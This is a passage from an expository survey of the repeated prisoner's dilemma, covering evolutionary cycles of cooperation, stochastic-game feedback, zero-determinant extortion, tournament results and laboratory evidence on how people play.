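García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that such a path leads out of every equilibrium if δ is high enough. To test whether populations follow these paths, they simulated players whose rules were finite automata, machines with a finite number of internal states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move made in a state, or change which state came next. The number of states had no cap, so mutations could eventually turn any such machine into any other. The simulated populations cycled repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80 per cent of the exits from equilibrium in populations of more than 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

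Earlier simulations were often too short to show whether cooperation would last. In 1987 Axelrod evolved populations of 20 for 50 to 150 generations, drawing on the 2⁷⁰ possible rules that could remember the last three rounds. Rules resembling TFT became common, but cooperation sometimes collapsed and then recovered. The physicist Kristian Lindgren later found similar cycles with memories of up to five moves in runs of up to 90,000 generations, even when players sometimes made mistakes. Boyd's result shows that stable rules can exist when players make mistakes, but not that a population will find one and keep it.

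Reducing the payoffs of complicated rules does not remove the cycles either. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) shows that ALLD, which needs only one internal state, is the only evolutionarily stable rule when complexity slightly lowers payoffs. If the reduction is small enough, slightly more complicated mutants can still spread by chance and open a path from defection to cooperation.

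### How assortment changes the cycle

*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) studies the same unlimited set of automata when players meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. Cooperation was unstable with repetition alone, but adding a little population structure led to a high average level of cooperation.

The earlier example suggests why. Suppose each player meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The table shows how common ALLC must become among TFT players before a rare defector can outscore them, with δ = 0.9 as before.

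| r | Can rare TFT players enter an ALLD population directly? | ALLC share that lets ALLD enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 44% |
| 0.1 | yes | 51% |
| 0.2 | yes | 58% |
| 0.3 | yes | 68% |
| 0.5 | yes | none |

Even slight assortment lets cooperation evolve without a neutral mutant, because TFT can invade defectors directly once r exceeds 1/21. Defectors can still return, but ALLC has to spread further before they can profit from it. At r = 0.5, defectors meet one another so often that they cannot invade even a population of only ALLC players.

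Assortment can also result from the rules themselves. *Repeated games with partner choice* examines players who can leave a partner and look for another. If cooperators stay together and leave defectors, most of the players looking for a partner are defectors, who then mainly meet one another. This lowers defectors' scores most when they are common, because a rare defector who loses one partner can easily find another cooperator to exploit.

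### When cooperation changes the payoffs

So far the payoffs have stayed the same while the population changed, but in many real cases, such as fishing or grazing, players' behaviour also changes what they can gain later. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) model this with a repeated game that can switch between two donation games. Cooperating costs c in both, but its benefit to the partner is b₁ in game 1 and the smaller b₂ in game 2. Mutual cooperation leads to game 1 in the next round and mutual defection to game 2.

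Let c be 1, b₁ be 1.8 and b₂ be 1.2. Two WSLS players are cooperating in game 1 when one of them defects for one round and then returns to WSLS. The table compares the defector's payoffs with what it would have earned by continuing to cooperate.

| Round | Moves | Game | Defector's payoff | Payoff from cooperating throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | D, D | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
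| 3 | C, C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In round 4 they are back in game 1, and the defector has lost 0.4 points. If they had always played game 1, round 3 would have been worth 0.8, and defecting would have earned 2.6 in total, more than steady cooperation. Defecting would also pay if they always played game 2. WSLS can therefore sustain cooperation here although it could not do so in either game alone. In general, defecting does not pay if:

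b₁ + 0 + (b₂ − c) ≤ 3(b₁ − c), so 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c

When b₁ and b₂ are equal, this becomes the usual requirement that b be at least 2c. The game that follows a single defection does not matter, because both WSLS players defect in that round and earn nothing in either game.

WSLS thus helps create the conditions it needs. Its users keep one another in game 1, where the benefit of cooperation is 1.8 times its cost, while a population of defectors remains in game 2, where the ratio is 1.2. Because 1.8 is below 2, anyone who measured payoffs only in the cooperative population would wrongly conclude that WSLS could not survive there.

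In simulations of 100 players, Hilbe and colleagues found that this feedback could produce almost full cooperation when neither game alone produced much. They then tried all eight ways the number of cooperators in one round could determine the next game. Cooperation evolved in only two, and both rewarded mutual cooperation with game 1 and punished mutual defection with game 2. In a larger model with four players and five games, cooperation was highest when any defection led immediately to the least valuable game. It was lowest when all five games were equally valuable, even though the benefits of cooperation were then always high.

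Players may not know which game they are in. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that some games support cooperation only if players have this information, while in others cooperation is most common without it.

Feedback can also work against cooperation. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, consider a shared resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. Their players do not reciprocate. If n is the state of the resource, from 0 when it is depleted to 1 when it is full, each payoff is:

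payoff = (1 − n) × payoff when depleted + n × payoff when full

Suppose defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating when the resource is full and 2 points less when it is depleted. At state n, where 0 is depleted and 1 is full, the advantage of defecting is 4n − 2 points, so defectors spread when the resource is more than half full and cooperators spread when it is less than half full. Cooperators are most numerous when a recovering resource reaches the halfway point, so it keeps growing. Defectors then spread, and by the time the resource has fallen back to half, they are numerous enough to deplete it further. The population and the resource can therefore keep cycling.

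Hilbe and colleagues find that if cooperating earns less than defecting in every state of the resource, feedback alone cannot sustain cooperation among players who play only once. Cooperators also need reciprocity, because it lets players consider how their moves will affect later rounds.

*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds reciprocity to a model like that of Weitz and colleagues. All players use the same reactive rule, which sets their probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and after the other player defects. These two probabilities shift gradually towards whatever would earn more in the current state of the resource. The probabilities and the resource can both settle into a stable oscillation. The population's level of forgiveness then keeps changing, because each change in behaviour alters the resource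 and therefore the payoffs.

### What "best" can mean in a changing population

A rule can still be best for one player who joins a large population and has almost no effect on it. In the first example, ALLD is the best of the three rules for a player who joins in generation 0, and TFT is best for one who joins in generation 10. If many players follow this advice, they change the population, and the advice no longer holds.

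As cooperation spreads through a population, the best rule may change, and so may the best settings of a single rule. In a very long donation game, for example, GTFT can safely forgive 44 per cent of defections when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is fixed at 1.8, but only 17 per cent when it is fixed at 1.2. If cooperation itself raises the ratio from 1.2 to 1.8, a level of forgiveness that suits the established population would have been too generous when cooperation began.

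García and van Veelen argue that, because every equilibrium in their model can be overturned, research should focus less on how sophisticated rules are and more on how new ones arise. The results of Tkadlec and colleagues support this, since the variety of rules that mutation produced made defection less stable, even when the benefit of cooperation only slightly exceeded its cost.

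## Ways to judge a rule when the population is unknown

Someone who must choose a rule before knowing who else will play needs a standard for comparing rules across populations. Axelrod ranked rules by average score. Other standards are just as easy to define and often favour different rules.

### Eight criteria and four rules

The table shows the points per round that a single newcomer earns in a large population where everyone else uses a single rule. The games are very long, with Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 1 per cent. GTFT forgives one defection in three.

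| Newcomer | Among ALLC | Among ALLD | Among TFT | Among GTFT | Among WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3.01 | 1.02 | 2.25 | 2.97 | 2.25 |
| GTFT | 3.00 | 0.69 | 2.92 | 2.97 | 2.77 |
| WSLS | 3.97 | 0.54 | 2.25 | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| ALLD | 4.94 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 2.36 | 2.99 |

The next table judges the four rules by eight criteria, with the best result in bold where one rule leads.

| Criterion | Definition | TFT | GTFT | WSLS | ALLD |
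|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average over the five populations | 2.30 | 2.47 | **2.53** | 2.48 |
| Matches won | Opponents, out of five, that the rule outscores | 2 | 1 | 2 | **4** |
| Median rank | Middle one of its five places among the four rules | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | **1** |
| Worst-case score | Lowest score in any of the five populations | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.54 | **1.03** |
| Greatest regret | Largest shortfall from the best of the four rules in the same population | 1.93 | 1.94 | **0.98** | 1.86 |
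| Total welfare | Points per player when everyone uses the rule | 2.25 | **2.97** | 2.95 | 1.03 |
| Evolutionary stability | Whether it keeps out rare users of the other three | no | yes | no | yes |
| Chance of taking over | Probability that one user's rule displaces 99 defectors | **7%** | below 0.01% | almost 0 | 1% |

Each of the four rules leads on at least one criterion. ALLD has the best median rank because it comes first in three of the five populations. It comes last in the other two, but how badly it does there doesn't affect the median. ALLD also has the highest worst-case score, since always defecting guarantees at least the punishment payoff in nearly every round. TFT can never win a match without mistakes, but it wins two here because it retaliates for the accidental defections of ALLC and GTFT more reliably than they retaliate for its own.

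GTFT passes the stability test only narrowly, and the result depends on which rivals the test includes. A TFT newcomer earns 0.0006 points a round less than the GTFT players, but a newcomer that alternated between cooperation and defection would earn 2.98, slightly more than they do.

The choice of populations affects the result as much as the choice of criterion. Without the population of unconditional cooperators (ALLC), GTFT has the best mean score (2.34), the best median rank (2) and the smallest regret (0.34). WSLS and ALLD led on these criteria only because they exploit ALLC.

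Mean score suits a player who will meet many partners and can tolerate a few bad games, while worst-case score suits one who cannot. Regret measures how much a player could lose by not knowing the population. Someone choosing a rule for a whole community would use total welfare, which ranks ALLD last.

### Axelrod's first tournament with other formats

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, applied other formats and criteria to the score table of Axelrod's first tournament. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted TFT.) They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, held a round robin in each group, and sent the three winners to a final. They calculated the result for all 756,756 ways to form the groups.

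| Program | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry, originally 2nd | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| The entry originally 6th | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Nydegger's entry, originally 3rd | 41.5% | 10.2% |

TFT reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of its finals. Its opponents there were usually other nice programs, and nice programs all score about 600 points against each other. A few points decided these finals, so the results show how sensitive first place is to the format, but not that TFT played much worse than the winners. In a round robin of only the eight nice programs, TFT tied with three others for last place.

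TFT ranks last of the fifteen programs by matches won. The program that won the most matches came eleventh on points. Across the fifteen, the rank correlation between points and matches won was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a noisy tournament of 223 programs held in 2004, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

Rapoport and colleagues note that most sports reward wins rather than goals or points scored. But a goal in football matters only because it helps to win the match, whereas points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma represent the benefits players want. Counting wins makes sense if a player gains by finishing ahead of a particular rival. Otherwise, it rewards a program for winning a match with 204 points when both players could have scored 600.

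They also question Axelrod's payoffs and conjecture that TFT would not win if T were 200, R 1, P −1 and S −200. They did not run this tournament, but the arithmetic supports the conjecture. Without mistakes, TFT can finish behind its partner by at most T − S. That is 5 points with Axelrod's payoffs, where steady cooperation over 200 rounds earns 600, but 400 points with the proposed payoffs, where the same cooperation earns 200.

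Their broadest criticism is that Axelrod never defined what makes a rule effective. In a round robin, a program's rank also depends on matches between other programs, as happened with the two kingmakers.

### Rules that win matches by extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered rules that can do far better than their partners without always defecting. These memory-one rules, called zero-determinant strategies after the determinant in the proof, force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does.

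Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof. Treat a player's last move as a probability of cooperating, 1 for C and 0 for D. The rule then raises or lowers that probability for the next round by an amount proportional to:

(own payoff − P) − χ(partner's payoff − P)

Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the player's chance of cooperating always stays between 0 and 1. The expression therefore averages zero too, so:

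own average − P = χ × (partner's average − P)

If χ is greater than 1, the rule is extortionate, and the player's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the partner's. With Axelrod's payoffs and χ = 3, one such rule cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. A partner who always cooperates earns 1.91 points a round and the extortioner earns 3.73. These scores are 0.91 and 2.73 above the punishment payoff of 1. The partner can refuse by defecting, but this also lowers its own score. In Press and Dyson's numerical trials, partners who kept adjusting their rules to raise their own scores always ended up giving the extortioner its maximum. TFT is the fair case, with χ = 1.

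Extortion works badly among extortioners. If each of two players must gain three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, so they earn 1 point a round. An extortioner also earns 1 point against TFT, which forces the two averages to be equal.

As extortioners spread through a population, they meet each other more often and gain nothing from those encounters. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, extortioners can invade unconditional cooperators, but they stop spreading when they make up a third of the population. Everyone then earns 1.6 points a round, compared with 2 before the extortioners arrived. In populations of more than four, WSLS outscores extortioners whatever the mix of the two rules. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed every memory-one rule, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, where reducing a rival's score matters almost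 as much as raising one's own.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also finds that these rules are not evolutionarily stable. They can become stable if their users recognise one another and exploit only outsiders, but this advantage lasts only until the outsiders evolve ways to defeat that recognition.

Extortion can last when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes living inside them. If the microbes evolved much faster, they adapted to the hosts' extortion by cooperating, and the hosts took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion had a similar advantage over human partners in laboratory experiments, but only when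 the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer.

Replacing P with R in the relation, again with χ above 1, gives a generous rule:

own average − R = χ × (partner's average − R)

The generous player never outscores its partner, and it bears the larger share of the loss whenever the pair falls short of full cooperation. The partner does best by cooperating fully. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous rules of this kind resist replacement in all but the smallest populations.

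Tournaments show the same contrast. According to *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), ALLD won the most matches in Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, followed by Extort-2, an extortioner with χ = 2. TFT, GTFT and the generous ZD-GTFT-2 won none. Knight, Harper and colleagues ran a larger tournament of 204 strategies for *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024).

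| Rule | Rank by score | Points a round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, a trained rule | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| ZD-GTFT-2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
| TFT | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| WSLS | 88 | 2.62 | 10% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% |
| ALLD | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

Extort-2 and ALLD beat nearly every opponent head to head but finished near the bottom overall. Extort-2 spent 65 per cent of its rounds in mutual defection, and ALLD spent 80 per cent.

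### Thousands of random line-ups

A single tournament, however large, tests a rule against only one set of opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper varied both the opponents and the conditions. In each of 11,400 trials, they randomly drew 3 to 195 strategies from a pool of 195 and chose a random match length of 1 to 200 rounds. Each line-up played four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both. All 45,600 tournaments used Axelrod's payoffs.

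To compare results from fields of different sizes, they calculated a normalised rank by dividing each strategy's rank, counted from 0 for the winner, by the number of its rivals, so 0 is first place and 1 is last. They judged each strategy by its median normalised rank over all the tournaments of a given type. For the main analysis, they kept only the noisy tournaments with error rates of at most 10 per cent, and the random-ending ones with at most a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each round.

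| Type | Tournaments analysed | Best strategy and its median | Median for Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11,400 | Evolved HMM 5, 0.007 | 0.017 (4th) |
| Noise | about 1,150 | DBS, 0 | 0.008 (2nd) |
| Random ending | about 1,130 | Evolved FSM 16, 0 | 0.013 (2nd) |
| Noise and random ending | 117 | Raider, 0.022 | 0.048 (4th) |

No strategy led in more than one type of tournament. DBS, Au and Nau's program for telling accidental defections from deliberate ones, won at least half of its noisy tournaments but came only thirteenth in standard ones. TFT was not among the top fifteen in any type. But the last column shows that one strategy, Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, finished in the top four in every type. It is a sixteen-state machine that a computer trained in noisy matches.

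Glynatsi and colleagues then looked for behaviour that correlated with a good rank. The table gives rank correlations with the normalised rank, where lower is better, so a negative number means that more cooperation was associated with a better rank.

| How often a strategy cooperated | Standard | Noise | Random ending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.32 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| After CC | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
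| After CD | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| After DC | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| After DD | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Strategies that cooperated more often tended to rank higher in standard tournaments but lower under noise. This is probably because noise makes unforgiving strategies defect for the rest of the match, so a cooperative player keeps giving points to partners that no longer reciprocate. Strategies that cooperated more often after mutual cooperation still tended to rank higher under noise alone.

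Glynatsi and colleagues revise Axelrod's advice accordingly. They recommend being nice when there is no noise or matches are long, retaliating readily in short matches, being generous under noise, being a little envious and clever, and adapting to the environment. The advice on generosity has mixed support. Under noise, tournament winners often forgave a defection about half the time, but across all strategies, more forgiveness after CD correlated with a worse rank under noise as well. Both results could hold if an intermediate amount of forgiveness works best, since a correlation can detect only a steady trend in one direction.

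In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average player. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest this helps explain TFT's early success, because a rule that copies each partner ends up cooperating at close to the average rate, even when that rate is unknown.

### Rules trained on one pool

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) produced ten of the fifteen best strategies in the standard tournaments, as reported in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They had a computer vary the settings of lookup tables, finite-state machines and small neural networks, and keep the versions that scored best against more than 170 known strategies. They then ran a 176-strategy tournament 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained rules took the top eleven places, and TFT never won.

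The trained rules never defected first, and they retaliated quickly against opponents that did. Even a trained memory-one rule came tenth, ahead of WSLS and the zero-determinant rules. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation (CC), about half the time after its partner exploits it (CD), never after it exploits its partner (DC), and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection (DD).

A rule's success against the pool it was trained against does not show how it would do elsewhere. Harper and colleagues provide a partial test by rerunning the tournament with a 5 per cent error rate. They had trained one sixteen-state machine without noise and another with it.

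| Sixteen-state machine | Score without noise | Score with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
| Trained with noise | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |

Training with noise lowered the machine's score by 0.03 points a round when there were no mistakes and raised it by 0.14 when there were, so it is a good choice for someone who does not know which conditions to expect. It did not work for every design. A noise-trained lookup table finished eleventh in the noisy tournament, behind several rules that had trained without noise. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, which won the standard tournament, dropped out of the top fifteen in the noisy one. DBS won about three quarters of the repetitions at 5 per cent noise but did not win at 1 per cent with the same settings.

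These tests changed the conditions but kept nearly the same opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues varied the mix of opponents with random line-ups, but drew them from the same library that had supplied the training opponents. Neither set of tests shows how the trained rules would do against strategies from another source, and Harper and colleagues themselves say that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

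### Fitting a rule to its environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which heuristic is best overall. In *Why Heuristics Work*, he defines the study of ecological rationality as finding the kinds of environment in which a heuristic succeeds or fails. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), he applies this idea to social behaviour and argues that heuristics such as imitation are good or bad only in relation to where people use them.

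Gigerenzer's stated condition for TFT is that the other players also use it, and that the game allows them to cooperate or defect but not to leave. TFT does well in that setting if nobody makes mistakes, but ALLC does equally well. With mistakes and long games, TFT is a poor choice there, because GTFT earns more among TFT players than TFT does. TFT has an advantage over more forgiving rules when some of the other players are defectors, a case the condition leaves out. A fuller condition would also give the error rate, the length of the game and the payoffs.

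The main objection to choosing a rule by its fit with the population is that a player who does not know the population cannot tell which rule suits it, even with a complete account of when each rule does well. Past results are an uncertain guide because they come from earlier populations.

### Learning the population during the game

One answer is a rule that adapts to each partner. Knight and colleagues found that the highest scorers among their 204 strategies did this, extorting weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. In a simulation where all strategies began with equal shares of the population and successful ones grew, the two highest scorers also ended with the largest shares.

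But learning about a partner can be expensive. If nobody makes mistakes, a player who never defects first cannot tell ALLC, TFT and Grim apart, because all three cooperate in every round. To find out, the player has to defect once. Over 200 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, a player who defects on the first move and then plays as well as possible gets these results:

| Partner | Score if always cooperating | Score after testing the partner | Difference |
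|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 600 | 1,000 | +400 |
| TFT | 600 | 599 | −1 |
| Grim | 600 | 204 | −396 |

The test is therefore worthwhile only if there are at least about as many unconditional cooperators as Grim players. A player using an adaptive rule can learn which kind of partner it has, but whether the test is worthwhile depends on the population, which the player doesn't know. Noise leaves less need for deliberate tests, because accidental defections also reveal how a partner responds.

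### Choosing for a stated range

Another approach is to choose a rule that does reasonably well across a specified range of populations. Suppose a player expects an unknown mixture of TFT and ALLD, again in very long games with a 1 per cent error rate. A rule's regret is greatest in one of the two pure populations, so only those need to be checked.

| Rule | Among ALLD | Among TFT | Greatest regret |
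|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT, forgiving one defection in ten | 0.92 | 2.82 | 0.11 |
| GTFT, forgiving one in three | 0.69 | 2.92 | 0.34 |
| TFT | 1.02 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| WSLS | 0.54 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| ALLD | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.86 |

In both populations, the slightly forgiving rule scores within 0.11 points a round of the best of the five rules, though it is not the best in either. A player can therefore choose it without knowing how many defectors there are.

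The choice still depends on the range of populations considered. If the range included a population of unconditional cooperators, the slightly forgiving rule could fall about 1.9 points behind ALLD. Deciding whether to include such a population requires some knowledge of the environment, so the objection still partly holds. But stating the range makes the assumption visible and lets others test the rule outside it. If many people are likely to adopt the rule, the range should also include populations in which it is already common.

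A player can also start from properties that a rule must have, as *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* describes. One such requirement is that no partner can gain by deliberately defecting, and it sets the safe limit on GTFT's forgiveness. A rule that meets this requirement meets it in every population, because the requirement concerns only what a partner can earn against the rule. But meeting it doesn't guarantee the rule a good score against partners that defect anyway.

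## How people play repeated games, with each other and with machines

Economists have measured how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the designer of a program that will play with people does not have to guess what population it will meet. In the usual laboratory experiment, anonymous participants play games of random length for money over a computer network, with a new partner for each game.

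### How cooperation depends on δ and the payoffs

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students each play between 23 and 77 such games. T was always 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, while R and δ varied between groups. The last four columns give the estimated share of players using each rule late in the session.

| δ | R | Chance of Grim above which cooperating pays | First-round cooperation | ALLD | TFT | Grim | WSLS |
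|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | none | 10% | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% | 78% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% | 53% | 38% | 0% | 2% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% | 11% | 33% | 27% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |

The third column assumes that the partner uses either Grim or ALLD. It is the random-mixing threshold for reciprocators among defectors, applied to one player's beliefs instead of a population's composition. Cooperation is risk-dominant when this threshold is below one half, which requires:

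δ > (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

For Axelrod's payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.6, slightly more than the 0.5 needed for Grim to be an equilibrium. It is higher because a player who is unsure of the partner also has to consider the loss from cooperating with a defector.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. By a participant's seventh game, first-round cooperation averaged 56 per cent in games where cooperation was risk-dominant and 16 per cent in the others. But risk dominance did not guarantee that most people cooperated, as the row for δ = 1/2 and R = 48 shows.

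Experience greatly strengthens the effect of δ. For one set of payoffs, the pooled estimates give these rates of first-round cooperation:

| Game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49% | 62% |
| 7th | 30% | 69% |
| 15th | 20% | 81% |

Participants also learn from chance events. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely after a game of fifteen rounds than after one of five. Similar groups with the same payoffs can therefore develop different habits, especially when their initial beliefs are close to the threshold. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected their partners to do. Their expectations were generally accurate, but beliefs about the partner's strategy varied substantially from person to person.

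ALLD, TFT and Grim together account for most players in 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette compare strategies. WSLS never accounts for a sizeable share. The relative shares of ALLD, TFT and Grim depend on how an experiment makes later rounds count for less. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that, at the same discount rate, people defected more and used Grim less if they expected longer interactions.

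### How researchers infer a rule from choices

Choices reveal only part of a strategy, because ALLC, TFT and Grim look alike until someone defects. Researchers therefore start with a list of candidate rules, allow for occasional departures from them, and estimate what share of players following each rule would make the observed choices most likely.

If people depart from their rule 10 per cent of the time, a player whose partner defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2 will cooperate and then defect with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under TFT or Grim, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under ALLC. If the player then cooperates in round 3, the probability of all three choices is 0.73 under TFT and 0.08 under Grim. The method combines such evidence from all of a person's games, so a few informative games can determine how to interpret many uninformative ones.

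Dal Bó and Fréchette also describe experiments that asked participants to specify their strategies directly, and the estimates from choices agreed well with the answers. But the results can be misleading if the list omits a popular rule, because a similar rule then absorbs its share. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, reanalysed late games from the 2011 experiment with a longer list. These are the two sets of estimates for δ = 3/4 and R = 40:

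| Rule | Original list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 11% | 11% |
| ALLC | 30% | 0% |
| TFT | 33% | 21% |
| Grim | 27% | 4% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | not included | 22% |
| Two defections for each one received | not included | 35% |
| Suspicious TFT | not included | 8% |

The share of unconditional defectors is the same in both columns, while the share of unconditional cooperators falls to zero. Sampling error is also large, with a standard error of 19 percentage points on the original 33 per cent for TFT and 20 points on the 27 per cent for Grim. We can therefore be much more confident about how many people reciprocate than about which reciprocal rule they use.

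### Slower retaliation when moves go wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues studied repeated games with mistakes at the Harvard Decision Science Laboratory. Their 384 participants played donation games that continued after each round with probability δ = 7/8, for an average of eight rounds. In most sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they could not tell a partner's accidental defection from a deliberate one.

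In the table, leniency is how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often a player who had retaliated went back to cooperating.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness | Players using lenient rules | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% | 18% | 29% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 62% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 60% | 14% |
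| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 63% | 23% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 82% | 5% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% | 40% | 7% |

When mistakes were possible and the b/c ratio was at least 2, most people used rules that retaliate only after two or three defections. Some of these rules, such as tit-for-two-tats, then return to cooperation, while others, such as the lenient versions of Grim, never do. TFT's share was below 10 per cent in these treatments. Many participants said afterwards that they had assumed their partner's first defection was an accident. People were more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, and Fudenberg and colleagues had no explanation for this.

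These rules look back further than the memory-one strategies that most evolutionary models allow. Rules that look back at most one round accounted for 76 per cent of players in games without mistakes and 33 per cent in games with mistakes. People could also have been lenient by forgiving at random, as GTFT does. The basic method would misclassify GTFT players as users of tit-for-three-tats, so Fudenberg and colleagues added random rules to the list. Most of the leniency still appeared to come from longer memory.

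They chose the payoffs at b/c = 4 so that WSLS would be an equilibrium, but found no evidence that anyone used it in the games with an error rate of one in eight. They suspect that people find it unnatural to cooperate after mutual defection. They also question Wedekind and Milinski's conclusion that most players in their experiment were Pavlovian, since those players rarely cooperated after mutual defection either.

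One limit of these estimates is that the fitted model implies people departed from their assigned rule 9 to 12 per cent of the time, even after allowing for the moves that the computer reversed. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, and it succeeded.

### How the three rules would score against people

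Without mistakes, the scores of TFT, GTFT and WSLS against the populations estimated in the 2011 experiment would differ only in how much each strategy loses to ALLD. With δ = 3/4 and R = 40, TFT would average 152 points a game, GTFT (with q = 1/3) 151, WSLS 150 and ALLD 144. With R = 32, where 65 per cent of players always defect, TFT would average 101, GTFT 93, WSLS 91 and ALLD 109.

Fudenberg and colleagues simulated the scores of TFT, WSLS and ALLD against the populations they had estimated at an error rate of 1/8. The GTFT scores below come from a direct calculation with the same population shares, which also reproduces the simulated TFT scores to within about 1 per cent. All scores are in points per game, and each act of cooperation takes 2 points from the player who cooperates.

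| b/c | TFT | GTFT, q = 1/3 | WSLS | ALLD | Best rule that people used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.7 | ALLD, 3.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.5 | Grim after two bad rounds, 9.0 |
| 2.5 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 12.1 | 11.3 | Two defections after two in a row, 14.7 |
| 4 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 25.4 | 21.0 | Tit-for-two-tats, 29.7 |

TFT does better here than its poor record against itself suggests. When it defects by accident, a lenient partner usually does not retaliate, so a long exchange of retaliation is less likely. For the same reason, GTFT gains little from its generosity. At b/c = 4, it earns 2.9 points more than TFT from each TFT player but 3.1 points less from each defector, and this population has 7 per cent TFT players and 23 per cent defectors. Against tit-for-two-tats, GTFT earns only 0.2 points more than TFT.

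Lenient partners are a problem for WSLS. If it defects by accident against tit-for-two-tats, the partner keeps cooperating, and WSLS defects again because defecting has just earned it T. The partner retaliates after the second defection, but the two don't return to mutual cooperation without another mistake. Instead, WSLS repeats the pattern D, D, D, C while its partner repeats C, C, D, D. At b/c = 4, WSLS then averages 3.5 points a round instead of the 6 it would get from steady cooperation, and its partner averages 1.

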